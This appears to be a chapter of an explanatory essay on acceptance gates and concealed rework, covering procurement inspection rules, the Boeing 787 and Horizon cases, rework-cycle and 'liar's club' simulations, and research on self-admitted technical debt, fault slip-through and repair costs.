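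When one of the exceptions applies, the government can require the contractor to correct or replace the goods at no extra charge, or to repay a fair part of the price. If the contractor has still done neither ten days after a notice, the government can have someone else do the work and charge the contractor for it. These remedies concern the defective item, but what the buyer has since built on it may be worth far more. For many kinds of goods, though not for information technology or construction, Part 46 of the *FAR Overhaul* generally makes the government bear the loss when a defect in accepted goods damages its other property.

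The inspection clause also covers contractors who keep resubmitting the same work until it passes by luck. They may not offer rejected or corrected goods again without disclosing the earlier rejection. Part 46 also requires officials to discourage repeated offers of faulty goods, for example by noting them in the contractor's performance record. The next inspector then knows to look harder. Few automated test systems give reviewers that warning, because they show a pass on the fifth attempt the same way as a pass on the first.

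### What if the buyer needs the work now?

Buyers often knowingly accept incomplete work because somebody is waiting for it. Part 46 calls this conditional acceptance and requires the contractor to correct or complete the work by a specified date. If the gap is serious, the contracting officer needs technical advice that the item is safe and will work as intended, information about what is wrong or missing, and a recommendation with reasons. The office responsible for the technical requirements must agree. The government should generally withhold at least enough to cover the cost of finishing the work, plus the related profit, and the officer must record how the amount was calculated.

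The skipped currency test in the previous section had a deadline, but no money or responsible person assigned to it. If finishing the foreign currency support would cost £8,000 and a normal profit on that work is £1,000, the firm should hold back at least £9,000. The builder then has a reason to come back, and if they never do, the firm can use the money to pay someone else.

Withholding on this basis works only for gaps the buyer knows about. For the rest, construction contracts commonly rely on retention money and a defects period. The standard forms of FIDIC, the International Federation of Consulting Engineers, are widely used on large international projects. Under them, the buyer keeps back a percentage of each payment, releases half of the total when it takes over the works, and the rest after a defects notification period, commonly a year. The contractor must fix faults reported during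 that time. Only the certificate issued after the defects period counts as acceptance, so the buyer can move into the building without accepting it.

US federal practice is less generous to the buyer. Part 32 allows the government to retain up to 10 per cent of a construction progress payment, but only where progress has been unsatisfactory, and officials are not supposed to use retention as a substitute for good contract management. Retention deprives careful contractors of cash as well as careless ones, and a contractor who expects it may raise the price.

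The protection from retention also has limits. If the firm retains £5,000 and the hidden gap would cost £15,000 to fix, a builder with no reputation to protect may prefer to lose the £5,000. The defects period may also end before the gap shows. If foreign credit notes arrive at random, on average once every two years, a twelve-month period has only a 39 per cent chance of including one.

A warranty can extend the period, but it costs money. Part 46 directs officials to weigh that cost against factors such as how hard it is to detect defects before acceptance and how much harm they could do. It also allows the government to inspect less if the warranty is adequate. That is reasonable for a stand-alone item that the supplier can easily replace. But when three later stages will depend on an importer, inspecting it now is worth much more than a free repair in a year.

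### Why inspect before covering up?

Some work is easy to inspect for a few days and very expensive to inspect afterwards. An engineer can check the steel reinforcement in a floor by looking at it until the contractor pours the concrete. Under the FIDIC forms, the contractor must therefore notify the engineer when work is ready, before covering it up. The engineer must then either inspect it without unreasonable delay or say that no inspection is necessary. If the contractor covers the work without giving notice, the engineer can require the contractor to uncover it and put it right again at the contractor's own expense.

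The standard US construction clause lets the government have finished work torn out for examination before final acceptance. The contractor pays for the examination and rebuilding if the work proves materially defective through the contractor's fault, and the government pays if the work is sound. An official with only a vague suspicion will hesitate to risk that expense, whereas the FIDIC notice lets the engineer inspect the work while inspection is still cheap.

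For manufactured goods, Part 46 requires inspection at the contractor's plant if inspecting elsewhere would mean uneconomical disassembly or destructive testing. Under the same part, complex items have qualities "not wholly visible in the end item", so the buyer has to establish conformity in stages, through checks during purchasing, manufacture and assembly.

The inspection rule may also suit software, including work by coding agents, because repairs to code get larger once later stages depend on it, even though the code is never physically covered.

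### The Boeing 787: a finished exterior

Boeing rolled out its first 787 at Everett, Washington, on 8 July 2007. It looked finished but was largely a shell. Many of its systems were missing, and temporary fasteners held parts of the structure together because the permanent ones were in short supply.

Boeing had planned for suppliers around the world to deliver large sections with the wiring and other systems installed, so that its own workers could join the sections within days. Instead, suppliers shipped sections with work still to do, which the aircraft industry calls travelled work. Final assembly workers had to complete it out of sequence, in places that would have been easier to reach at the supplier's factory.

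Boeing was then aiming for a first flight around the end of the summer. On 5 September 2007, about two months after the ceremony, it postponed the flight to between mid-November and mid-December, citing out-of-sequence work, parts shortages and unfinished software. In October it delayed the flight again and pushed back the first deliveries, due in May 2008, by about six months. When it announced another delay in April 2008, it still cited unfinished work passed on by suppliers, as well as unexpected rework.

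The 787 first flew on 15 December 2009, more than two years later than planned. Part of the delay had causes other than the unfinished shell. A strike stopped work for weeks in 2008, and in 2009 Boeing had to reinforce the structure where the wings meet the body.

A rollout is also a weak gate. No airline took delivery of the aircraft, and no regulator certified it, on the basis of the rollout. The event showed investors and customers something that looked like a finished aeroplane on the promised date, and its builders then resumed the work needed to make it fly.

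### Horizon: accepted with known faults

The UK Post Office introduced the Horizon computer system in its branches from the late 1990s to record sales and cash. ICL Pathway, a company in the Fujitsu group, built it. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of the branches, could have to cover a shortfall in their accounts with their own money.

The contract tied acceptance to the faults found in trials, which the two sides recorded as acceptance incidents and graded by severity. A single high-severity incident, or too many of medium severity, could block acceptance. In the summer of 1999 the Post Office and ICL Pathway disagreed about how serious several incidents were. These included one about terminals that froze or crashed, one about the quality of the helpdesk, and one about differences between the accounts produced in branches and the transaction data reaching the Post Office's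 central systems.

The Post Office and ICL Pathway negotiated a supplementary agreement, dated 24 September 1999, to settle the dispute. The Post Office accepted Horizon while work on the outstanding problems continued, and the next phase of the rollout depended on meeting agreed targets. ICL Pathway was to add checks to detect mismatched accounts. Rollout resumed in January 2000.

As in a careful conditional acceptance, the Post Office knew about the incidents and could still refuse to proceed at a further gate. But a target for the rate of accounting errors does not show why they occur, and a trial can count only the errors that somebody notices. The trials were also a poor way to judge the code. A 1998 internal ICL Pathway report, which the later public inquiry examined, had severely criticised the quality of the branch accounting software and raised the possibility of rewriting it. ICL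 Pathway kept the existing code and went on repairing it.

In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts many times. It held that the original version, which branches used until 2010, was "not remotely robust". In July 2025, the first volume of the final report from Sir Wyn Williams's statutory inquiry concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original system could make errors, while the organisation maintained that its data was always accurate. Courts convicted hundreds of subpostmasters and other branch workers in cases that relied on that data.

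### Why did one debt surface within months and the other last for years?

The 787 needed its missing parts for the next step, because it could not fly without working flight controls. The people who inherited the unfinished work could also see it plainly, and they worked for the company that had to fix it. Boeing could delay the bad news by a few weeks, but it could not deliver the aircraft to an airline with the problem still hidden.

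A branch could open every morning with a faulty Horizon terminal because most transactions went through correctly. When an error occurred, it looked like a cashier's mistake or a theft. The subpostmaster who saw the shortfall could not examine the underlying records or the code, and the people who could had reasons to blame the branch. Unlike the 787's failure, which pointed back to the unfinished work, Horizon's errors seemed to be the user's fault.

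Acceptance in 1999 only partly explains the harm. Some of the later bugs came from changes made after acceptance, and a large system will have faults even after a much stricter trial. The Post Office chose to pursue subpostmasters for the shortfalls and to prosecute many of them, and it failed to disclose what it and Fujitsu knew about errors. If it had treated unexplained shortfalls as possible software faults, the same bugs would have caused far less damage, and each complaint would have been a chance to find a bug.

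## What happens to reported progress when known rework is concealed?

Faults surfaced within months in the 787 but took years to surface in Horizon. People who build computer models of large projects estimate this delay and use it to calculate how far reported progress exceeds actual progress and how much later the project will end.

### Cooper's rework cycle

The method grew out of a legal dispute in the 1970s, when Ingalls Shipbuilding, part of Litton Industries, claimed $500 million from the US Navy for overruns on two shipbuilding programmes. A consultant, Kenneth Cooper, built a simulation to estimate how much of the overrun came from the Navy's delays and design changes. According to *Naval Ship Production* (Cooper, 1980), the Navy agreed to pay $447 million in June 1978, and the model was the basis for at least $200 million of that. The System Dynamics Society's *Litton Wins $500M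 Settlement in Shipbuilding Project Dispute* dates the modelling to 1976 and says its core, the rework cycle, was not given that name until 1993.

*The rework cycle* (Cooper, 1993) starts from the usual picture of a project, in which work flows from "to be done" to "done" at a pace set by the number of staff and their productivity. It then adds quality, the share of completed work that will never need redoing. The rest must be redone, but at first nobody knows which tasks those are, so they sit in a pool of undiscovered rework that progress reports count as finished. Most of it surfaces in later stages or tests, sometimes years later, after other people have built on it.

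Suppose a team completes *R* tasks a week, including repairs, and gets a share *q* of them right. *U* is the amount of undiscovered rework, and *T* is the average time before somebody discovers a faulty task. A tutorial for the simulation package Vensim sets the weekly rate of discovery at *U*/*T*, which gives

change in *U* per week = (1 − *q*)*R* − *U*/*T*

*U* stops growing at (1 − *q*)*RT*, when people find old faults as fast as the team creates new ones. If the team completes 10 tasks a week, gets 80 per cent right and takes 10 weeks to discover a fault, *U* climbs towards 20 tasks.

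On a project of 200 tasks, this team runs out of known work in week 23 and can honestly report that it has finished. About 18 tasks (9 per cent) are still defective. Hiring more people would hardly help then, because the team can repair only defects that have been found, and fewer than two are found each week. A fifth of the repairs are also faulty. It takes another 36 weeks for the number of defective tasks to fall below one.

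If the team discovers faults in 5 weeks instead of 10, it reports completion a week later, in week 24. But the number of defective tasks falls below one in about week 38 instead of week 59.

The formula unrealistically treats all faults as equally easy to find. If the invoice importer misreads every date, whoever builds the tax stage will notice on the first day, but an error in foreign credit notes may still be undiscovered when the project ends. The Vensim tutorial also warns that the discovery time is unlikely to stay constant.

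### How far do honest reports run ahead?

Cooper's firm applied the model to dozens of development projects. A second article, *The Rework Cycle* (Cooper, 1993), reports that quality ranged from 0.9 to below 0.1. Commercial software projects did best, partly because many of them adapted existing products. In advanced military aerospace, design teams typically went through at least four full rounds of rework. Discovering the need for rework usually took between a quarter and three quarters of the time planned for the original design.

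Managers can estimate quality from their revision records. If 500 drawings reach revision A and 350 of those later need a revision B, the quality of the work on revision A was 1 − 350/500, or 0.3. The typical time between rounds of revisions gives the discovery time.

With middling values for both, Cooper calculates that an earnest manager might report 90 per cent when the project is really 75 or 80 per cent complete. He measures real progress as the hours spent so far as a share of the hours the project eventually takes. At one client, a thousand people developing a large new system reported about 70 per cent completion, and a year later they still reported about 70 per cent. Cooper concluded that real progress had risen from around 30 per cent to 60 per cent during what the client called the "lost year", while the team kept discovering that work it had counted as done was defective.

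These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary projects. Cooper acknowledges that managers seldom call in consultants when work is going smoothly, and his construction projects were power stations and warships costing over $1 billion each. He also had a method to sell. But the lost year can occur without anyone lying, so even a reviewer who fully trusts the builder has reason to doubt the reported percentage.

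### The 90% syndrome in a chip project

Engineers call this pattern the 90% syndrome. A project gets to about 90 per cent complete on schedule, stalls, and finishes after about twice the planned time. *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) quotes a senior manager who said, "We can tell you how long it will take, plus or minus a project." His company's projects took 225 per cent of the projected time on average, with a standard deviation of 85 per cent.

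They studied two custom chips at a leading US semiconductor firm. The plan for one, which they call Rattlesnake, allowed 34 weeks for a single pass from product definition to production. The project seemed to be 79 per cent complete at the deadline. Then tests of the first prototype revealed major problems, tests of the second revealed more, and the team finished in week 81. The other project, Python, was 73 per cent complete at the end of its 39-week schedule. Progress then slowed from 1.8 to 0.9 percentage points a week, and the chip took 69 weeks in total.

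Ford and Sterman built a simulation of Python in which each stage has its own rework cycle. A completed task goes to quality assurance, which either approves it or sends it back. Approved work passes to the next stage in batches. If a later stage finds a fault in work it received, its engineers must agree on a remedy with the stage responsible, which then repairs the task and has it checked again. Other stages must also redo any work they built on the faulty task.

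The model also requires an estimate of how much of each stage can begin before the previous one is complete. Ford and Sterman asked the people involved, who disagreed. A marketing representative and the product architect, who supplied the specifications, thought design could start when few were ready, but the design manager and a designer, who had to use the specifications, thought they needed most of them first.

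The simulated project stalls in much the same way as the real one, even though it has as many people as it can use. Ford and Sterman therefore argue that a well-staffed, competently managed project can suffer from the 90% syndrome. Much of the time goes to waiting for people to find faults and send them back to the stage that can fix them.

### What does concealment add?

The faults in the pool so far are ones that nobody has noticed. A companion article, *The Liar's Club* (Ford and Sterman, 2003), considers faults that engineers have found and decided not to mention. The faulty task is approved and passed on as if it were sound.

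Let *f* be the share of tasks that need rework, *e* the chance that a check finds the fault, and *c* the share of found faults that the stage conceals. The share of all checked tasks that moves on with a fault is then

*f* × (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))

If 30 of 100 tasks are faulty and the checks find 80 per cent of them, a team that reports every fault it finds sends 24 tasks back and unknowingly releases 6. If the team conceals half of what it finds, it sends back 12 and releases 18. The next stage then receives three times as many faulty tasks, even though the engineering and the checks are equally good in both cases.

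To match the Python project, Ford and Sterman assumed that teams in the definition, design and prototyping stages concealed half of the rework they knew about. They then ran the simulation with no concealment and with full concealment. Total work is given as a percentage of scope, the number of tasks in the project, so 134 per cent means that the teams did a third of the project twice.

| Known rework concealed | Project ends | Total work, as a share of scope | Errors released, as a share of scope |
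|---|---|---|---|
| None | about week 62 | 134% | under 1% |
| Half (the calibrated case) | close to week 69 | 155% | 5% |
| All | about week 77 | 200% | 6.8% |

For most of the original 39 weeks, the project with full concealment appears to be ahead of the one without concealment. A manager comparing the two by reported progress would prefer it and would probably reward the people running it. Later, testing uncovers the errors concealed in the other stages, and the reported percentage falls for ten weeks. The project finishes 15 weeks later than the one without concealment.

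Even with no concealment, the project finishes 23 weeks late because the plan assumed that no task would be repeated. That delay accounts for more than half of the 38-week overrun when all known rework is concealed. Concealment harms the delivered work more than the schedule. Without it, fewer than one task in a hundred is delivered with an error, but concealing even half of the known rework raises that to five in a hundred.

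### Why do managers keep each other's secrets?

The article is named after a weekly meeting at a defence contractor that people there called "the liars' club". The project team leaders at the meeting all concealed that their own parts were late. Each hoped that somebody else would have to confess first, because the whole schedule would then slip and the others would have time to catch up without taking any blame.

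Ford and Sterman found similar habits elsewhere. Engineers at an electronics company delayed reporting problems to avoid the paperwork for a design change. A manager at a car maker described a rule against telling anyone about a problem until you have the solution. Keeping quiet also spreads the repairs over a longer period and makes senior managers less likely to intervene or replace whoever is in charge.

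Ford and Sterman describe the club as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did than if both did. Suppose managers A and B each know of a problem in the other's work. Ford and Sterman describe the payoffs only as small or large, so the figures here are illustrative.

| | B stays silent | B exposes A |
|---|---|---|
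| **A stays silent** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −4, B gets 3 |
| **A exposes B** | A gets 3, B gets −4 | A gets −2, B gets −2 |

If managers A and B meet only once, each does better by exposing the other, whatever the other does. Both problems then come out, which is bad for the managers and good for the project. Most people who study the prisoner's dilemma look for ways to help the players cooperate. Here, cooperating means staying silent, so the company should want the managers to expose each other.

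But managers on a long project meet every week, and probably again on the next project. If A exposes B today, A gains 2 more than by staying silent. If B then retaliates at every later meeting, A loses 3 each time. Silence is the better choice for A whenever the chance of another meeting is at least 2/(2 + 3), or 40 per cent. For managers who meet weekly, the chance is far higher.

The company can end this arrangement by changing the payoffs. If both managers got 1 for disclosing everything, the same as for silence, neither would need to fear retaliation and the arrangement would collapse. Ford and Sterman therefore recommend rewarding early disclosure, though they expect the culture to be harder to change. They report that engineers who rise into senior positions, and presumably remember the club, sometimes respond by pushing for even faster schedules.

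Betrayal in this game means exposing a colleague's problem, so the game explains silence about inherited faults better than silence about a manager's own faults. Silence about inherited faults matters a great deal for gates, because the reviewer learns what a later stage finds only if that stage reports it. In the earlier estimate, one clean tax stage lowers a reviewer's suspicion of the importer from 30 to 8 per cent, but only if the tax team reports every gap it notices. If the team reports only half of them, suspicion falls only to about 20 per cent.

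Some problems also can't be solved in secret. *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, an earlier working paper (Ford and Sterman, 1999), mentions a car whose starter, headlights and other systems together needed twice the power the alternator could supply. No team could see this from its own figures, and fixing it required all the teams to compare figures.

### Why does overlapping the stages make concealment worse?

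Many companies try to save time by starting each stage before the previous one has finished. Suppose the importer's programmers discover in week 3 that their record has no currency field, but don't tell anyone until week 10. A builder who began the tax stage in week 2 now has eight weeks of code to revise, but would have had none to revise if the stage had begun in week 10.

Overlap also creates more faults to conceal, because people work from specifications that are incomplete or still changing. Ford and Sterman found that engineers on compressed schedules checked less. One admitted that his team would still analyse how a part might fail, but less thoroughly.

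In the simulation, increasing the overlap by 50 per cent raises the errors released from 1 to 1.4 per cent of scope when everyone is honest, and from 6.8 to 9.8 per cent when everyone conceals. *The Liar's Club* states that the extra overlap saves almost 30 weeks without concealment and only 11 weeks with full concealment. It is plausible that concealment reduces the saving, but the size of the difference is doubtful. A saving of 30 weeks would mean the honest project finished around week 32, but the scale of the article's chart starts at 70 per cent of the calibrated duration, or about week 48.

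With half of the rework concealed, the extra overlap shortens the project by 22 per cent and reduces total work from 155 to 127 per cent of scope, but errors released rise from 5 to 6.7 per cent. A manager who tracks only time and cost would conclude that the overlap had clearly succeeded.

### How much weight can the simulation bear?

The results come from a model fitted to one project at one firm, and they vary between versions of the model. In the 1999 working paper, full concealment delayed the same chip by 11 weeks instead of 15.

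Nobody measured how much rework the Python team concealed. Ford and Sterman estimated that it concealed half, and wrote that their fieldwork suggested teams often conceal more. Their estimate is within the range that Basten and colleagues observed in experiments, but the participants in those experiments were students working for small payments, who may behave quite differently from chip designers with careers at stake.

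The close match between the simulated and the real project does not help to settle the figure, because *e* and *c* appear in the formula for faulty work passed on only as *e*(1 − *c*). If checks find 80 per cent of faults and the team conceals half of those, the effect is the same as if checks find 40 per cent and the team conceals none. Progress records alone therefore cannot distinguish a secretive team from one that tests badly. The evidence that people concealed anything comes from the interviews. This equivalence makes the result more widely useful to a reviewer, though, because faults that a builder never noticed will delay the project just as much as faults the builder hid.

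Reported progress can also stall for reasons other than concealed rework. *Why Good Projects Go Bad*, by Taylor, Ford and Johnson, discusses two reactors at Watts Bar in Tennessee that should have been running by the middle of 1977 but were then 57 and 49 per cent complete. The reported percentages later stagnated or fell. The owner had attributed early delays to a redesigned containment vessel, trouble obtaining redesigned parts, and steel plates that were thicker than planned.

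Taylor and colleagues use this case to introduce a simulation in which repairs create work outside the original plan, such as temporary supports for a floor while builders replace the column beneath it. If each discovered fault adds *r* extra tasks, and a share 1 − *q* of all tasks turns out faulty, the backlog grows as work proceeds once (1 − *q*)(1 + *r*) exceeds 1. The threshold is four extra tasks per fault when *q* is 0.8, but only two extra tasks for every three faults when *q* is 0.4. Their model reuses the structure of the earlier one and does not test whether concealment has the effects that Ford and Sterman predicted.

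Ford and Sterman's most important assumption for gates is that final testing finds and reports every error it could find. The errors that still reach the customer come from the product definition, since a chip can match its specification and still not do what the customer wanted. They chose this assumption to be cautious, because real tests miss errors and real testers also face deadlines. It also produces much of the delay, because the concealed faults come back for repair at the end. With a weaker final test, the simulated project would finish sooner and look more successful, but more faults would reach the customer.

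## How long does deferred work last in ordinary software, and what does it cost when found?

Ford and Sterman had to estimate how much rework the chip designers concealed, because nobody had recorded it. Software projects keep better records, since most store their code in a version control system that saves every change with its date and author. If a programmer writes "TODO: handle credit notes" in March and somebody deletes the line in June, researchers can find both dates years later.

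Researchers use the term self-admitted technical debt, or admitted debt for short, for shortcuts that programmers acknowledge in code comments. A reviewer may still not learn of admitted debt, because the comment may be in a file that they never open.

### How do researchers find admitted debt?

Potdar and Shihab introduced the idea of self-admitted technical debt in 2014. According to *A Survey of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Sierra, Shihab and Kamei, 2019), they read 101,762 comments from four large open-source systems (Eclipse, Chromium OS, the Apache HTTP Server and ArgoUML) and identified 62 phrases that signal debt, such as "hack", "fixme" and "hope everything will work". Between 2.4 and 31 per cent of the files contained such comments, depending on the system.

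Experienced developers wrote most of the comments admitting shortcuts, and tight deadlines made no difference. This doesn't necessarily contradict Austin's argument that deadlines cause shortcuts, because the developers in his model hide theirs. Experienced developers may be better at recognising shortcuts and less afraid to admit them.

Searching for fixed phrases is easy but inaccurate. Bavota and Russo, who repeated the study on 159 systems in 2016, checked a sample of the flagged comments and found that over a quarter did not describe debt at all. Later researchers trained classifiers on comments that people had labelled by hand. They compare methods by F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged comments that really are debt) and recall *R* (the share of real debt that the method flags):

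F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Sierra and colleagues report a score of 0.123 for the phrase list and 0.737 for the best classifier. If three quarters of the comments the list flagged were genuine, its score would mean it found only about 7 per cent of the debt that human readers recognised. Counts based on the list are therefore probably too low.

Most of the technical debt that developers admit in code comments concerns poor design rather than incomplete features. In 2015, Maldonado and Shihab classified 33,093 comments from five projects and found 2,457 that admitted debt. Depending on the project, 42 to 84 per cent of these were about poor design and 5 to 45 per cent were about incomplete features, such as a note in the build tool Apache Ant that a function had "no methods yet".

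### How soon does it disappear?

*An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues, 2017) followed comments through the history of five Java projects, with more encouraging results than the two earlier studies. The removal rates for Potdar and Shihab come from *FIXME* (2022), a later study of admitted debt in database code.

| Study | Projects | Admitted debt removed | Time before removal | Removed by its own author |
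|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potdar and Shihab | 4 | 26.3–63.5% | – | – |
| Bavota and Russo | 159 | 57% | over 1,000 saved changes on average | 63% |
| Maldonado and colleagues | 5 | 40.5–90.6% | median of 18–172 days | 54.5% on average |

*An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021) gives average times of 82 to 613 days for the same five projects, several times the medians. The averages are higher because some admitted debt lasts much longer than the rest, in some cases more than ten years.

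These times also cover only the comments that developers eventually removed, an average of 74 per cent across the five projects. If half of those go within 172 days, only 37 per cent of all the admitted debt has gone by then. Some of the rest will be recent, but a reviewer who hears that the median debt lasts less than six months could easily underestimate how much remains after that.

Developers told Maldonado and colleagues that they mostly removed debt while fixing bugs or adding features, and seldom as a separate task. Debt therefore tends to survive in code that nobody needs to change. This is harmless in the terrible but stable code Fowler describes, but more worrying in a credit-note stub, which people may leave alone because they think it is finished. Debt also lasted longer when someone other than its author removed it, which suggests that it becomes harder to remove once the author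 moves on.

Recording technical debt in an issue tracker, a shared list of bugs and tasks, may help get it fixed. Researchers who read 500 issues from two open-source projects, Hadoop and Camel, found 152 items of admitted debt, most of which developers had fixed. The median time to fix an item was 25 hours, and the average was 872 hours, or about five weeks. But people often open an issue for work they are about to start, so the tracker may not fully explain these results.

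### Does a missing comment mean a finished job?

A comment can vanish without anyone doing the postponed work. Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, re-examined the removals that Maldonado and colleagues had collected. Depending on the project, 25 to 60 per cent of the comments disappeared because somebody deleted the whole class or method (a unit of code) that contained them. Another 33 to 63 per cent disappeared when somebody changed the method. In the remaining cases, somebody removed only the comment, perhaps because it was out of date or the developers had decided to live with the problem. Only about 8 per cent of removals came with a note that mentioned the debt.

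Zampetti and colleagues treat the deletion of a whole class or method as accidental removal. This seems slightly too strict, because replacing forty copies of an import routine with a single good one would delete the old comments and also repay the debt. However, a change to a method does not prove that the debt was repaid either, since the programmer might have fixed something else. If 74 per cent of comments disappear, and 33 to 63 per cent of those disappear along with a change to the method, then at most about 25 to 47 per cent of all admitted debt ends with a repair to the existing code. This range is rough because it combines an average with the extremes of individual projects, but it is well below the 74 per cent removal rate.

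### What about debt that nobody admits?

These figures include only debt that its author noticed and was willing to write down. Hidden debt often goes unnoticed or unrecorded, and its lifespan could be longer or shorter. It might last longer because no comment reminds people to return to the code. It might also be shorter-lived, because programmers may admit mainly the shortcuts they consider tolerable, whereas an unnoticed error that breaks the tax stage will last less than a week.

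Admitted debt may also be less dangerous than unadmitted debt. *Examining the Impact of Self-Admitted Technical Debt on Software Quality* (Wehaibi and colleagues, 2016) compared files with and without admitted debt in five open-source systems. According to Sierra and colleagues' summary, the study found no clear link between admitted debt and defects, and changes involving admitted debt were harder to make than other changes but less likely to introduce new defects. Perhaps programmers take more care near a warning, which unadmitted debt lacks.

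Automated code analysis can find some debt without relying on comments. Zabardast, Bennin and Gonzalez Huerta (2020), in *Further Investigation of the Survivability of Code Technical Debt Items*, studied 31 open-source systems from the Apache Foundation and two industrial cases. Code debt tended to last a long time in the open-source systems, while the companies removed it faster. But this analysis looks for flaws in how code is written, so it can miss a tidy dictionary of hard-coded answers.

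Another approach is to use the debt that programmers admit in code comments to predict where they should have admitted more. Sierra and colleagues describe TEDIOuS, a tool that uses the structure and readability of code to recommend when to flag a design problem. When its developers tested it on projects it had not been trained on, 67 per cent of its recommendations matched debt that programmers had admitted, and it found 55 per cent of such debt. Some of the other recommendations may point to real debt that nobody had commented on. But because the tool is trained on admitted debt, it is unlikely to detect the kinds of shortcuts that programmers never admit.

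### What do programmers admit about AI-written code?

Some programmers now say in comments that an AI tool wrote the doubtful code. Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, searched public Python and JavaScript projects for comments about AI-generated code. They found 6,540 distinct comments, and in 81 of them the programmer also admitted to technical debt. One programmer kept a function suggested by the coding assistant Copilot but admitted having "no clue" what its text-matching pattern did.

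In 34 of the 81 comments, the programmer was unsure about the AI's code and put off checking it. In 22, the programmer blamed the AI for a fault or for redundant code. In 19, the AI had helped with existing debt, for example by drafting tests. The other six were unclear.

Al Mujahid and Imran compared the types of debt with Maldonado's earlier data on ordinary code. Design problems fell from 72 to 41 per cent, incomplete features rose from 14 to 21 per cent, and missing tests or checks rose from 2 to 21 per cent. At Maldonado's rates, their 81 comments would have included about 12 on incomplete features and 2 on missing tests, but there were 17 of each. Chance could explain the extra comments on incomplete features, but it is very unlikely to explain those on missing tests.

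The comparison has weaknesses. The older data came from Java projects, and a programmer may write a comment such as "generated by ChatGPT, please test" when their only worry is that nobody has tested the code. The sample also leaves out programmers who trusted the AI completely or didn't mention it.

The 81 comments also do not show how long AI-related debt lasts. Al Mujahid and Imran searched the code as it stood, so a comment deleted after a day was unlikely to appear. Controlled experiments in which later stages start from agent-written code can track inherited problems more directly.

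*Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (2026) reviews research papers and practitioners' articles and posts, and finds that both have raised more concerns about such debt each year since 2023. Many practitioners complain that developers add AI-generated code without fully understanding or checking it, which leads to duplicated code and missing documentation. The review counts how often people mention each kind of debt, so its figures don't measure how common the debt is.

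### How many faults does each gate miss?

Comments show little about which gate should have caught a problem. Damm, Lundberg and Wohlin developed a way to measure this, called fault slip-through, at the telecoms company Ericsson. They describe it in *Determining the Improvement Potential of a Software Development Organization Through Fault Analysis* (2004) and *Faults-slip-through* (2006).

The company first decides which gate should catch each kind of fault, usually the one where finding it would be cheapest. Whenever somebody finds a fault, they record both the gate that found it and the gate that should have. For the invoice program, the records might look like this:

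| Gate that should have found the fault | Found in importer tests | Found in tax tests | Found in acceptance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importer tests | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Tax tests | – | 40 | 10 |

The importer tests missed 40 of the 100 faults they should have found, so their slip-through is 40 per cent. The tax tests missed 10 of 50, or 20 per cent.

The gate that should find a fault may come long after the stage that introduced it. Suppose an invoice importer becomes unbearably slow with a million invoices. The slow code was written in the first stage, but no one could reasonably expect a quick test on a few files to expose it. If the company relies on a later load test to find such problems, and that test finds this one, the fault does not count as missed.

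The company can then estimate the avoidable cost. Suppose that finding and fixing a fault takes an average of 1 hour in the importer tests, 3 hours in the tax tests and 10 hours in the acceptance tests. The faults that slipped past the importer tests cost an extra

30 × (3 − 1) + 10 × (10 − 1) = 150 hours

and those that slipped past the tax tests cost an extra 10 × (10 − 3) = 70 hours. The company would gain more from improving the importer tests, even though most of their misses surfaced at the very next gate.

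Damm and colleagues applied this method to two completed projects at Ericsson. Faults that the implementation phase should have caught accounted for 85 per cent of the avoidable cost in one project and 86 per cent in the other. Ericsson also tried recording which kind of test activity had revealed each fault, which helps a team decide what to add to a weak gate. In one large industrial project, *Prediction of faults-slip-through in large software projects* (2014) found several techniques useful for predicting how many faults would slip through to each test phase.

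Slip-through counts only faults that somebody eventually finds. If the tax tests and importer tests use the same three sample files, the tax tests will find few importer faults, and the importer gate will look excellent. A system such as Horizon, whose users were blamed for its errors, could have had a low recorded slip-through for years.

### Do late repairs really cost more?

The 150 hours in the example depend on the assumption that a fault takes ten times as long to fix in the acceptance tests as in the importer tests. Many engineers would find this ratio modest. In his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, Barry Boehm charted repair costs for large systems built at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s. Costs rose steeply with each phase, by as much as a hundredfold on larger projects. Allman's explanation for the waterfall model also relies on the belief that repair costs rise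 this way.

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced the citations for the claim that errors cost more to fix the later they are found, and nearly all led back to Boehm's book or related work. One paper on NASA projects listed nine sources for this claim, but only Boehm's used data from real projects, and four of the others used invented examples.

Some independent evidence was available, but it was mixed. In a series of workshops, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that repairs on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, after delivery as in the early phases. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours to fix late. In most cases, the underlying data were no longer available.

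Menzies and colleagues then examined 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers log their working time in minutes and check their work against lists of common errors before testing it. These are the median times, in minutes, to find, fix and recheck a fault:

| Fault introduced in | Found in first review of that phase | Found in integration test | Found in system test | Found in acceptance test |
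|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 | – |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

None of the increases in this table was statistically significant. The only significant increase among all the combinations of phases tested was for planning faults, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in a unit test, an early test of a single component. Applying the times for coding faults (10, 13 and 16 minutes) to the invoice program would reduce the avoidable work caused by the importer tests' misses from 150 hours to two and a half.

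### Why do the results differ?

Menzies and colleagues used a strict test, counting late repairs as "very much" harder only if a repair in one phase took longer than the repairs in all earlier phases combined. For requirements faults, the median repair in system testing took 24 minutes, far less than the 100-minute sum of the medians for the seven earlier checks. That was still nearly double the original 13 minutes, an increase that would matter to a manager.

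The study could also have missed a real increase, because repair times varied too widely for differences to be easy to detect. For requirements faults found in system testing, the middle half of repair times spanned 108 minutes. The slowest tenth of requirements repairs took at least 42 minutes in the first review and at least 126 in system testing. The study is good evidence against a universal hundredfold increase, but much weaker evidence that delay doesn't lengthen repairs.

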